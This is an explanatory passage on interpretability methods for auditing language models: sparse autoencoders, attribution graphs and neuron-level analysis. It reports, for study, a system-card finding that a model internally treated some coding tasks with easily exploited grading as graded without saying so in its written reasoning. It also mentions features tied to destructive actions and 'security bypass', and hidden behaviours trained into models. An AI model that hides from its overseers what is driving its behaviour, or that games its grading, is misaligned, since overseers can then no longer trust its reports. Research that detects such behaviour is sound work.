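Auditors with access to a model's activations, the numbers its units produce at each layer, can look for causes that the model's stated reasons leave out. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual units, or neurons, were a poor starting point for people trying to understand a model, because one neuron often responded to several apparently unrelated things.

Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations h as a sum of simpler parts:

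h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is a number showing how active that feature is. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty for activity, so only a few of the many features are active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts this approach can locate.

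An attribution graph shows how the active features influence one another and the output for a particular text. In a well-known example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to raise the score of "Austin".

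The strength of each link is a feature's activity multiplied by its effect per unit of activity. If the Texas feature had an activity of 4 and each unit added 0.5 to the score of "Austin", the link would have a strength of 2. According to the graph, switching the feature off would lower the score by 2, and a researcher could test this on the network itself.

Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because changing the intermediate step changed the answer as expected. It doesn't rule out other routes to the answer, such as a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

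Each graph describes only a single output for a single text, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts they tried. Even the successful graphs left out much of the calculation. The graphs also describe a feature-based stand-in for the network, which, like other surrogates, may not match the original and needs to be tested against it.

### Internal checks before release

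Developers already use features to examine models before release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, has a section on the internal representations behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, explains that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to find the features that mattered most. The labels for these features included "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such labels describe the texts that activate a feature and are not evidence that the model feels guilt.

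The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reportedly describes a case where internal analysis found something the written reasoning left out. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, about 24% of training episodes in certain coding exercises with easily exploited grading contained internal signs that the model was treating the task as graded. The written reasoning almost never mentioned grading. Treating the task as graded affected how the model presented its work but not the code.

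This resembles the hint test, except that the researchers found the influence inside the model instead of planting it. A bank could in principle use the same method to look for a feature representing religion, then switch it off to see whether loan decisions change.

### More readable neurons

Research from late 2026 suggests that auditors may often be able to study neurons directly, without training a second network to find features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately, and that about another 7% have two related jobs. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it.

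In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model more formally. They wrote a short description of what each neuron responds to, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a language model's output. One neuron helps produce the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the author of a Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

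Researchers can also trace the steps behind an answer using neurons instead of features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in which a model must get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that handled individual steps, and changed the model's output by adjusting them. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. Using neurons also avoids the errors that a sparse autoencoder adds.

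But a model with readable neurons can still have too many to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 models needed to keep the rise in error to the same level. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At ten seconds per neuron, reading 286,000 descriptions would take 33 days without a break.

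Auditors will therefore have to ask narrow questions or use software to search the neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that tested causes inside a language model or compared them with its written reasoning. Such a study could use cases like the radiologists' and check whether the findings cited in the reasoning are the ones that change the diagnosis when researchers alter them inside the model.
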